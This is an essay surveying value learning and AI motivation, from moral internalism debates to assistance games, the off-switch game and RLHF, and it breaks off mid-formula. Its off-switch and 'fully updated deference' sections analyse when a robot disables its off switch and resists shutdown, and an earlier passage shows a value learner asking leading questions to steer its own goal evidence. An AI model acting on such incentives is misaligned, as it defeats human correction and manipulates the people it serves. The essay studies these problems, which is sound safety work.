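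Anti-Humeans such as Thomas Nagel and John McDowell explain the link by arguing that some beliefs can motivate. On one version, believing that it is right to keep a promise moves the believer directly, so a single state is both a belief and a desire. On another, the belief produces a desire, and the two together motivate action. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Alex Gregory asks whether desires might be beliefs about reasons for action. If any of these views is right, convincing a machine that it ought to help people could be enough to make it want to.

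Noncognitivists also tend to be internalists, because they think a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than a belief. On their view, the machine would have to acquire the motivating attitude before it could count as making the judgement, and no amount of information about people would supply that attitude. So only the anti-Humean explanation helps value learning, because it allows knowledge to produce motivation.

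### Could a superintelligence be bound to be moral?

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined an argument that takes this route:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. An agent that knows them is motivated to act on them.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would act morally.

In a later paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström calls the argument's three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but he accepts that if it were true, an AI that set out to make as many paperclips as possible would give up that goal once it understood morality. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives a version of the same reasoning, in which an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective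 values if there are any.

The third premise has to be much stronger than what most internalists believe. Suppose, with invented figures, that judging it wrong to kill people gives the AI a motive of strength 1, and that its desire for paperclips has strength 100. Strong internalism would be true of this AI, but it would still kill everyone to make paperclips. Häggström therefore states the premise as an internalism that compels the agent to act. The nearest precedent is Plato, as J. L. Mackie read him. On that reading, Plato trusts philosopher-kings with unlimited power because anyone who knows the Form of the Good will pursue it, whatever else they want. Mackie thought that objective values would have to motivate people in this way, and he concluded that no such values exist.

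The weaker premises have a fair amount of support. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. They were almost evenly split on internalism. 41.18 per cent favoured it, 44.80 per cent favoured externalism and 16.74 per cent answered "other", with the total exceeding 100 because respondents could choose more than one answer. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would accept both realism and internalism. The true share is probably lower, since realists seem more likely than others to be externalists.

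Value learning is meant to make an AI follow human values, but an AI that acted on objective moral truth would follow them only where people had got morality right. *Against Coercion* accepts that such an AI would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Häggström mentions the possibility, which Bostrom also discussed, that the true morality requires us to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

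### Reconsidering a goal

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that moral truth compels anyone. They reconstruct the standard warning from two premises, that superintelligent AI would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but only because they take "intelligence" to mean something different in each. An AI that could outmanoeuvre humanity would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. The claim that any intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

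Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary successor to the Go program AlphaGo. In the usual warnings, this system works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet it never concludes that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that the system would have the first kind of insight but not the second.

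Häggström answers that being able to consider a thought doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from believing that. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then promise-keeping isn't better, and a clever system won't think it is. Häggström recognises that this is an odd meaning for "better", so he also tries meanings that don't depend on the system's goals. For example, the system might see that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments more often than letting people live would. He expects it to reply that it cares about Go and not about the Ten Commandments.

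Häggström argues that a system would normally keep its goal, as Bensinger's genie did, because it judges any proposed change by the goal it already has. He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the paperclip-maker adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed. The paperclip-maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why it couldn't just see that preserving ecosystems was the worthier goal. Häggström replied that a system that switched for that reason had never had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that final goals of that kind can be stable, which the Tall Order would rule out.

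In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If they do, an AI with high general intelligence would be sensitive to ethical considerations by default, and engineers couldn't remove that sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. He doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

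### Dung's replies

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung responds to both Railton's argument and Müller and Cannon's. Bostrom's thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and skill at moral reasoning is an ability, not a goal. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and always correctly say what it ought to do, without any motive to do it. It could also reconsider its goals but, like Bensinger's genie, would usually have no reason to change them.

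One objection is that people do revise their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This reply is strained, since hunger strikers put a principle above food. And if only our drives were final goals, we would value honesty and our children's welfare only as means to eating and breathing. Dung's better answer is that humans and AI systems may differ, because engineers can set what an AI pursues separately from what it can do.

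Dung's reply to Railton is less decisive than it looks. He concedes that if moral and general learning are entangled, a superintelligence will very likely have good goals, though other goals remain possible, and that this would undermine the argument for existential risk. His reply depends on the claim that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the system already has. Anti-Humeans deny this, and Railton's word "responsive" seems to cover being moved by an ethical consideration as well as noticing it. But a default that holds for minds that learn as children do might not hold for language models.

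Dung then turns to the argument that Häggström examined. He grants strong internalism but denies that it helps, because he takes it to be a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral judgements cause. The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, someone who knows what morality requires but isn't motivated by it. Strong internalists usually accept that a professor of moral philosophy could be like this, but deny that the professor's verdicts are genuine moral judgements. R. M. Hare said that amoralists use words like "ought" in inverted commas, to refer to what other people call obligatory. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and still turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

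Bromwich's defence of internalism shows how far the relabelling can go. She borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert picks out sofas as reliably as anyone, but has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them. Albert applies the word correctly without understanding what a sofa is. Bromwich argues that an amoralist may likewise sort acts into right and wrong as accurately as anyone and still not understand the judgement "I ought to do this". That is a reasonable answer to externalists, who can't simply assume that using a word correctly is enough to understand it. But it means that a language model could score perfectly on a test of moral classification without making any moral judgements, so internalists couldn't use the score to predict its conduct.

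Dung's reply has a gap, however. He says that, on the internalist accounts he considers, the amoralist's failure has nothing to do with intelligence. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-Humeans trace a failure of motivation to a cognitive failure. Some virtue theorists, including McDowell, hold that a good person sees a situation as a whole in light of a conception of how to live, and that anyone who fully saw it that way would be motivated. If a superintelligence is better than us at every kind of cognition, it should also be better at seeing situations this way.

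Defenders of Dung could reply that this kind of seeing must differ from the skills that make a superintelligence dangerous. The amoral professor plans, argues, and predicts other people's moral verdicts as well as anyone, so those tasks don't require whatever the professor fails to see. An AI might lack it too and still be able to overpower us. The anti-Humean could insist that we shouldn't call such an AI a superintelligence, but then the dispute is again about how to use the word.

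Dung also says that a successful objection would have to show that a system needs particular final goals in order to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. He finds some evidence against this in reinforcement learning, where engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, including a pointless one such as going round in circles for a high score. He leaves open whether this would also hold for a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, or for systems trained in other ways. Railton's suggestion could still be right about those systems.

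### People who judge without being moved

Strong internalism applies to every possible judge, so one clear case of someone who sincerely makes a moral judgment and isn't moved by it would refute it. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies proposed that neurologists had already found such people among adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps to connect decisions with emotion. After surgeons removed a brain tumour, the best-known of these patients, EVR, lost his savings and his marriage through a series of poor decisions. Yet when Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested him in 1991, his knowledge of social and moral matters was intact. On Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning, which runs from 1 to 6, he scored between 4 and 5, at least as high as most adults.

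Roskies also relied on a 1990 experiment in which Damasio, Daniel Tranel and Hanna Damasio showed disturbing pictures to patients with this damage. Most people sweat slightly at such pictures, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity, but the patients' skin showed no change when they simply looked. Roskies took the missing response as a sign of missing motivation, but this inference is weak because the response returned when the experimenters asked the patients to talk about what they saw. EVR's history also looks more like an inability to plan than indifference to morality.

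Other replies question the patients' judgements. Michael Cholbi argued in 2006 that what people do is part of our evidence for what they believe, so we should doubt that the patients believe what they say. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) objected that the tests asked about hypothetical problems, whereas internalism concerns people's judgements about what they themselves ought to do at that moment. The patients' verdicts also aren't entirely normal. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six patients, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 with none. The six patients were more willing than the others to approve of acts such as smothering a baby whose crying would give away a group in hiding, though they gave ordinary answers to easier questions.

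The age at which the damage happens seems to matter. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues reported on two adults whose prefrontal damage dated from before they were 16 months old. Unlike EVR, both reasoned about moral problems at a childish level. Two cases can't establish much, but they fit Railton's idea that people need certain emotional capacities to learn morality, even if they can keep the knowledge after losing those capacities. The idea is harder to extend to machines, because language models learn to give sophisticated moral answers from text.

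Psychopaths are the more familiar candidates for amoralism. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups judged harms that involve physical contact less acceptable than harms at a distance, and the psychopaths' answers followed the same pattern as the other groups'. The title of the 2010 paper, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, states the conclusion. With only 14 psychopaths, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

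Later findings are mixed. Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 24 psychopathic prisoners with 24 others and found that the psychopaths were more likely to approve of indirect harms. Psychopaths with low anxiety were also more likely to approve of direct harms. Researchers have also tested whether psychopaths can tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to work. James Blair found in 1995 that ten psychopaths did this worse than ten other inmates. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tested 109 offenders with a method that made it harder to give answers just to look good. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict performance, although some components did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathy correlates only weakly with unusual moral judgement, at between 0.1 and 0.2.

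Psychopaths therefore seem to know most of what other people know about right and wrong. This counts against the idea that moral knowledge guarantees good conduct, which the Tall Order requires. It doesn't refute strong internalism, because a crime shows only that other motives were stronger. To refute it, researchers would have to show that an offender sincerely judged the act wrong and felt no reluctance at all, and none of these experiments measured reluctance at the time of a crime.

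Timothy Schroeder argues from the anatomy of the brain that belief cannot move anyone by itself. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he identifies desires with the workings of the brain's reward system, in which dopamine-releasing cells deep in the brain send signals to the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia help select one movement from the many that other regions prepare. In Parkinson's disease these cells die, and patients struggle to start moving even though they know what they want to do and can say so. Schroeder infers that thoughts produce action only with the help of the reward system, and therefore of desire.

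An anti-Humean who thinks that moral beliefs produce desires can accept all of this, since they might do so through the reward system. Parkinson's patients also still want to get out of their chairs, which suggests that the disease interrupts the path from wanting to moving rather than the wanting itself. Lauria and Deonna count the idea that the reward system is the key to desire among the "dogmas" that philosophers should re-examine. Schroeder's evidence is strongest against the claim that a moral belief moves the body directly, but it concerns human brains, and a machine needn't be organised the same way.

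### From "these people value it" to "I ought to do it"

Internalism concerns the first-person judgement "I ought to do this", whereas value learning produces only reports about other people's values. Hare's amoralist uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, which is roughly what a value learner is designed to do. Even the strongest internalism doesn't imply that such reports motivate anyone.

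Understanding a report about values does not by itself motivate anyone to act on them, which is probably for the best. If it did, an AI that inferred a torturer's reward function would feel some pull towards torture, and one that studied vegetarians and butchers would be drawn to both ways of life. A historian of the Inquisition would risk taking on the inquisitors' values.

Suppose a system controls drilling equipment and has learned that the residents of a street value quiet at night. To reach the judgement "I ought not to drill tonight", it needs a further premise, such as "I ought to give weight to what people value". That premise is a first-person moral judgement. If internalists are right, a system that sincerely accepted it would have some motive to respect people's values, and what it later learned about those values would direct that motive more precisely. Value learning would then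 be much more useful than Humeans expect, but only if the system first accepted the premise.

The system might reach this premise by its own reasoning. That would require something close to the Tall Order, and the reasoning could as easily lead to a premise about pleasure, or about duties that few people recognise, in which case the residents' wishes would count for little. Alternatively, designers could write the premise into the system as an instruction, or train the system to treat people's values as reasons. But an instruction that reliably guides a system's actions is already a goal, and so is a trained disposition to act on people's values. In both cases the designers would have supplied the motive, and internalists and externalists would disagree only about how to describe what they had done.

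Language models make the step look easier than it is, because they readily write sentences that begin "I ought to". A model can write the same sentence for a saint in a novel or a con artist who wants the reader's trust. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems have no mental states, and so can't act intentionally, and that they also lack moral understanding. If she is right, nothing they write expresses a judgement. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) sets conditions that a future system might meet. It would have to work out for itself which principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu thinks current language models don't meet these conditions, because their principles come from their makers and their training.

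Lu adds that an AI could have moral intentions without any of the desires or feelings that push people to act, much as someone may intend to keep a promise out of duty while having little wish to. This seems to separate intention from motivation only if motivation requires something like a felt push. An intention that led a system to keep its promises in varied circumstances, even when breaking them was easier, would count as a motive in the sense used here.

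The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people change their minds about what is right, their motivation usually changes too. Someone who decides that helping a stranger matters more than keeping an appointment stops hurrying to the appointment. The same pattern in an AI system would be better evidence of moral motivation than anything the system said. A system that is about to return a lost wallet to Ann, but returns it to Ben on learning that it is his, could simply be following a rule. It would be stronger evidence if the system stopped doing something it had always done after hearing a good argument that it was wrong, without being retrained and even though stopping set back its other aims. An externalist would attribute the change to a standing desire to do what is right, and an internalist to a genuine new judgement. An engineer who wanted to build a similar system would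 have to look for the same behaviour on either account.

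## Adding a fixed goal: serve whatever preferences are learned

A machine that has learned that the residents of a street value quiet at night still needs a reason to stop drilling. Its designers could give it the goal of serving people's preferences, without listing them, and leave it to find out what they are. The goal would stay fixed, and only the machine's beliefs about what the goal requires would change. Nick Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to realise the values he has described in a sealed envelope. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, notes that such a machine would have little reason to hurt anyone while working out what Bostrom had written, because hurting people would probably violate those values.

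### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an early design of this kind. The smile-counter had one utility function, which its programmers wrote. Dewey's value learner considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability of being the right one, which it revises as evidence comes in. In simplified notation, it picks the action a with the highest value of

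V(a) = Σ_w P(w | a) × [Σ_U P(U | w) × U(w)].

Here w is one possible outcome, including everything the machine would have observed by then. The part in brackets weights each candidate utility function's score for w by the probability that the candidate is the right one given the evidence in w, then adds up the results. The machine averages these sums over the outcomes that might follow from a, weighting each by its probability. It therefore does what it expects to be best according to whichever utility function is right.

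Suppose a serving robot thinks a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Tea is worth 10 to someone who wants it. Coffee is worth only 4 to someone who wants it, because the robot makes it badly, and the wrong drink is worth nothing. Without asking, serving tea has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and serving coffee has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 = 2. Asking first has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the robot asks, although nobody gave it a goal of asking questions.

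The designers still have to tell the machine what counts as evidence about the right utility function. Bostrom calls this the value criterion, and Petersen observes that much of the original problem remains in specifying it. Suppose the designers define the right utility function as whichever one the person endorses when asked. The robot could then ask, "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?", and nine people in ten might say yes. Under the designers' rule, asking this way has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the robot will ask the leading question.

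In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied when agents that learn their values have an incentive to interfere with the learning in this way, and described an "indifferent" agent without that incentive. Petersen calls the fault "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because the agent adjusts what it wants to suit how things are.

A better rule treats the preference as a fact that existed before the question. Suppose that everyone who wants tea says yes, and that four in five of those who want coffee also say yes to be polite. The leading question is then worth only 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4, so the robot does better by asking a neutral question. This rule works for drinks but is harder to apply where people form their preferences partly by talking them over, since there may be no earlier preference for the robot to discover.

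### Russell's principles and the assistance game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, condensed a similar design into three principles. As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates them, they come to this:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
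2. At the start, it is unsure what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes ultimately from how people behave.

The motive comes entirely from principle 1. Principle 3 supplies the evidence, and alone it would produce only something like the café's forecasting system. Principle 2 gives the machine a reason to pay attention to people only because the machine already has the objective in principle 1. The café's pricing machine could also start out unsure of people's preferences and learn about them from behaviour, but it would use what it learned to overcharge them.

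The mathematical version of this design is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They fix the machine's objective as getting reward for the person, and the machine uses what it learns only to work out what that reward is. This avoids a problem they identify with running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and having the machine act on whatever reward it infers. From people's behaviour in the morning, such a machine would learn that coffee is rewarding and try to get coffee for itself.

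The game has two players, a human and a robot. At each step both choose an action, and both receive the same payoff,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two actions, and θ is a parameter that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start. The robot knows only how probable each value of θ is, and has to learn the rest by watching and interacting. Because the payoff depends on the state of the world, it can be high when there is coffee in the person's cup and zero when the robot has poured some into itself.

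Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. So the robot can store everything it has learned about the person's values in a single descriptive representation. That belief moves the robot to act because the rules of the game make the human's reward the robot's reward too. A Humean would accept this design because the belief and the desire are separate, and the designers have supplied the desire.

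The shared payoff also gives the person a reason to teach. In the paper's example, a person makes two items of office supplies, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that took this for an ordinary demonstration would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Standard IRL assumes that people act as if no robot were there, so it doesn't allow for demonstrations like hers.

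### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine whose goal is to serve a person's unknown preferences would have the same reason.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. The robot can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can also switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person switch it off. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person blocks the action exactly when it is bad, deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

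So the robot leaves the switch alone, even though nobody gave it a goal of obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person decides rationally, deferring is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This requires the person's decision to depend on what the action is worth. If lightning knocked out the robot half the time, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

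Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the person wrongly blocks good actions one time in five. Acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot bypasses the switch. Sometimes people would want this. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

The robot stops deferring well before it is certain. Suppose the same person blocks every bad action and one good action in five.

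| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Worth of acting at once | Worth of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 7 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 8 |

With these figures, the robot stops deferring at a confidence of about 91 per cent. The paper gives a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is

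Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the chance that the person allows the action, and π′ is how steeply that chance rises with the action's true worth. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how good the person's judgement is. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it just as often but at random.

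A robot with no idea what people want is useless to them, so designers can't just make it as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to defer but less helpful, and the loss of helpfulness is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out when the robot defers to the human, given any belief it might hold and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this analysis models an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise their own utility, and that its robot never learns the person's preferences. Without that learning, the game doesn't test Russell's proposal.

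### When the machine has nothing left to learn

The robot deferred because the person knew something it didn't, but it might have a better way to find out. Suppose it can disable the switch, study the person until it knows whether the action is good, and then act only if it is. If studying the person reduces the payoff by 0.5, this plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5. Deferring to the person who wrongly blocks one good action in five is worth only 4.8, so the robot disables the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges this limitation of its model, in which the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from what the person does with the switch.

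Researchers at MIRI generalized this into an objection they call the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can about people's preferences, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer to people. If it foresees reaching that point, it may already have a reason to prevent a shutdown, which would stop it from finishing its learning and acting on the result.

This would be harmless if the machine always reached the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI isn't sure what that colour is, so it has something to learn from people. But if they run for the off switch shouting that they don't want any paperclips,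 it can treat their protest only as evidence about colours.

Defenders of assistance games reply that the machine went wrong because its hypotheses left out what people actually want. If the hypotheses include people's real preferences and the machine weighs the evidence well, it will learn what those preferences are. It will then resist a shutdown only when the shutdown would be worse by people's own standards, and it is hard to see why people should object to that.

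But people want an off switch largely in case they gave the machine the wrong hypotheses or rule of evidence, and its uncertainty doesn't protect them from that mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this a serious worry, because a person's behaviour fits many combinations of values and biases. Even unlimited observation could leave a machine confident of a wrong account that its starting assumptions favoured. It could then dismiss the person's protests as another bias.

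Some defenders answer that full updating is a long way off because human preferences are complicated, and that researchers could improve the machine's assumptions while it still had plenty to learn. This depends on people noticing mistakes early enough, and the robot in the table stopped deferring when it still had a 9 per cent chance of being wrong.

People may also know facts that the AI doesn't, which gives it a reason to defer even if it knows their preferences perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI has no incentive to defer if it knows everything the human knows, and always has one if it knows nothing that the human doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. This reason for deferring would also fade as AIs came to know more than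 people.

Designers can't solve the problem by making people's preferences impossible to learn fully. If the machine could learn nothing about those preferences from human behaviour, it would gain nothing by deferring and would act on the average of its hypotheses. The alternative is to make accepting shutdown a goal in its own right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that uncertainty isn't enough to make machines safe, and that they need other features too, including utilities in which no amount of one good can outweigh another. A machine that gave shutdown this kind of priority would accept it however confident it was, but it would then have a second motive, added by its designers rather than learned from anyone's preferences.

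### Whether the learned goals are means or ends

Machines routinely learn goals in the service of other goals. Petersen's example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and came to value its queen above its knights. It values the queen only because queens help to win games, and it will sacrifice one if that leads to a win. Value learning is supposed to give a machine new final goals, and Petersen sets out an argument, with roots in Aristotle and Hume, that this is impossible:

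1. Learning differs from arbitrary change, such as a blow to the head, because feedback guides it.
2. Feedback measures how far the system is from some standard.
3. A system that adjusts a goal to meet a further standard is treating that goal as a means to meeting the standard.
4. So the standard was the system's final goal all along, and the system didn't learn it.

Bostrom accepts this for his own value learner, whose learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". Petersen thinks this kind of learning is enough. He compares it to Scrooge's change from hoarding money to spreading good cheer. We could say that Scrooge acquired a new final goal, or that he had always wanted to be happy and found out what happiness involved. According to specificationism, people can reason about their final ends by making vague ones more precise. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and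 Mohseni, 2025) gives this idea some formal support, with a theorem about the value of refining one's values that parallels the standard result about the value of information.

When an assistance-game robot gives tea to someone who wants it, giving the tea is itself what satisfies her preference, so what the robot has learned isn't quite a means to its goal in the way that a queen is a means to winning at chess. Still, the robot serves tea only because she wants it. If she goes off tea, it will stop, whereas a robot that had adopted tea-serving as a final goal would carry on. This makes the robot easy to correct, but its commitment to honesty or kindness would be just as conditional. It would be honest for as long as it believed that people preferred honesty, and it would help a cruel person to be cruel unless its goal also counted the victims' preferences.

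Petersen himself proposes starting with many simple goals. A machine might get some reward for smiles, some for laughter, some for people's reports that they are happy, and some for the absence of coercion, with constraints on how these combine. He hopes that the machine, in trying to make sense of them all, would arrive at happiness as the idea that connects them. How the goals are combined matters a great deal, which Petersen illustrates with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's invented figures, Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61.

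Petersen admits that the right recipe would be hard to find, and that with a superintelligence there might be no second attempt. His proposal also doesn't refute the argument above, because the designers choose the simple rewards, and he suggests that the machine's true final goal would be the drive to make those rewards cohere, a drive it could never learn.

### Where a trained network would get the goal

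Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast robots with employees, who already have their own desires. They write that misalignment in AI arises entirely because the machine lacks information that its principal has, since designers who could describe the correct reward function could program it in. That is true of a robot whose program contains an explicit objective. But developers of a trained network can write down "serve people's preferences" and still have to get the network to pursue it, which is the task Yudkowsky considers hard.

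In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained networks to play an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house from a design that only the player can see. Both get +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one, whoever makes it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

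The shared reward alone didn't produce a helpful assistant when Laidlaw and colleagues first trained one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant built none of the house, and a simulated player needed 203 actions with it and 200 without it. The researchers think it learned to do almost nothing because the clearest signal early in training was that placing or breaking blocks usually loses points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions made it slightly more active, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

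AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its network predicts the design, and another predicts the player's next actions. During training, a search program uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and choose those with the highest expected reward, and a third part of the network learns to imitate its choices. The predicted design is a descriptive representation, and the search program, which people wrote to maximise reward, turns it into action. This assistant built 27.0 per cent of the house and cut the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158.

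The researchers then removed the search program and let the trained network choose its own moves. The network built 27.3 per cent of the house, and the player still needed 158 actions. So the finished assistant didn't need a separate component to calculate rewards and pick the best move. The designers had supplied the motive, and training made it part of the network's dispositions.

With a more realistic simulated player, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. A network that had only learned to predict players' actions, and acted when it was confident of them, built 2.3 per cent. Further training to imitate an expert human assistant raised this to 2.9 per cent. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. These results suggest that training a network to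 predict people's actions is a poor substitute for training it to help them. They are weaker evidence against imitation, because the imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions with the expert, while AssistanceZero could practise at length in simulation.

The trained network's goal is harder to identify. Petersen describes a frog that snaps at a small metal ball. The frog may have been after a fly, or food, or any small dark moving thing, and its behaviour doesn't show which. Similarly, an assistant that seems to have learned to build what the player wants may instead have learned to build typical houses and to avoid having its work undone. Petersen suggests that richer senses and more flexible behaviour leave fewer plausible interpretations. Players noticed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed similar ones, on houses it had never seen in training.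 This fits a goal of following the player's design better than it fits a fixed building habit, but it doesn't rule out a goal of avoiding corrections.

The training program could score every block because it had the design, but nobody has a comparably complete specification of human values. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying assistance games to language models by writing descriptions of many tasks, having one model play a user with a task in mind, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it. Because the judge would see the task description, an assistant that only fooled the user would score badly. For coding, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees. But the assistant would learn whatever the judge rewards, so it would serve people's preferences only as far as the task descriptions and the judge's verdicts captured them.

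## Adding reward: training a system to want what it has learned to recognise

Developers can reward a trained network for doing what people prefer, though they can't write that goal into it directly. Language model developers mostly do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a learned model of people's preferences supplies the reward. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) proposes a more direct method for a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, which is to find where the system represents human flourishing and edit the system so that it likes the idea. Both methods start with a learned representation of what people value, then add a step to make the AI act on it.

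### From a score to a policy

RLHF begins with a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Developers take a language model that can already write sensible answers and set aside a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy. They have the model answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With no other constraint, it might drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly, so they also penalise it for moving away from the reference. They are looking for the policy π that maximises

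E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, r is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy matches the reference and grows as the policy departs from it. β sets how strongly that departure is penalised, so a larger β gives the scores less influence, whereas in the formula for noisily rational choice it gave them more.

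The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

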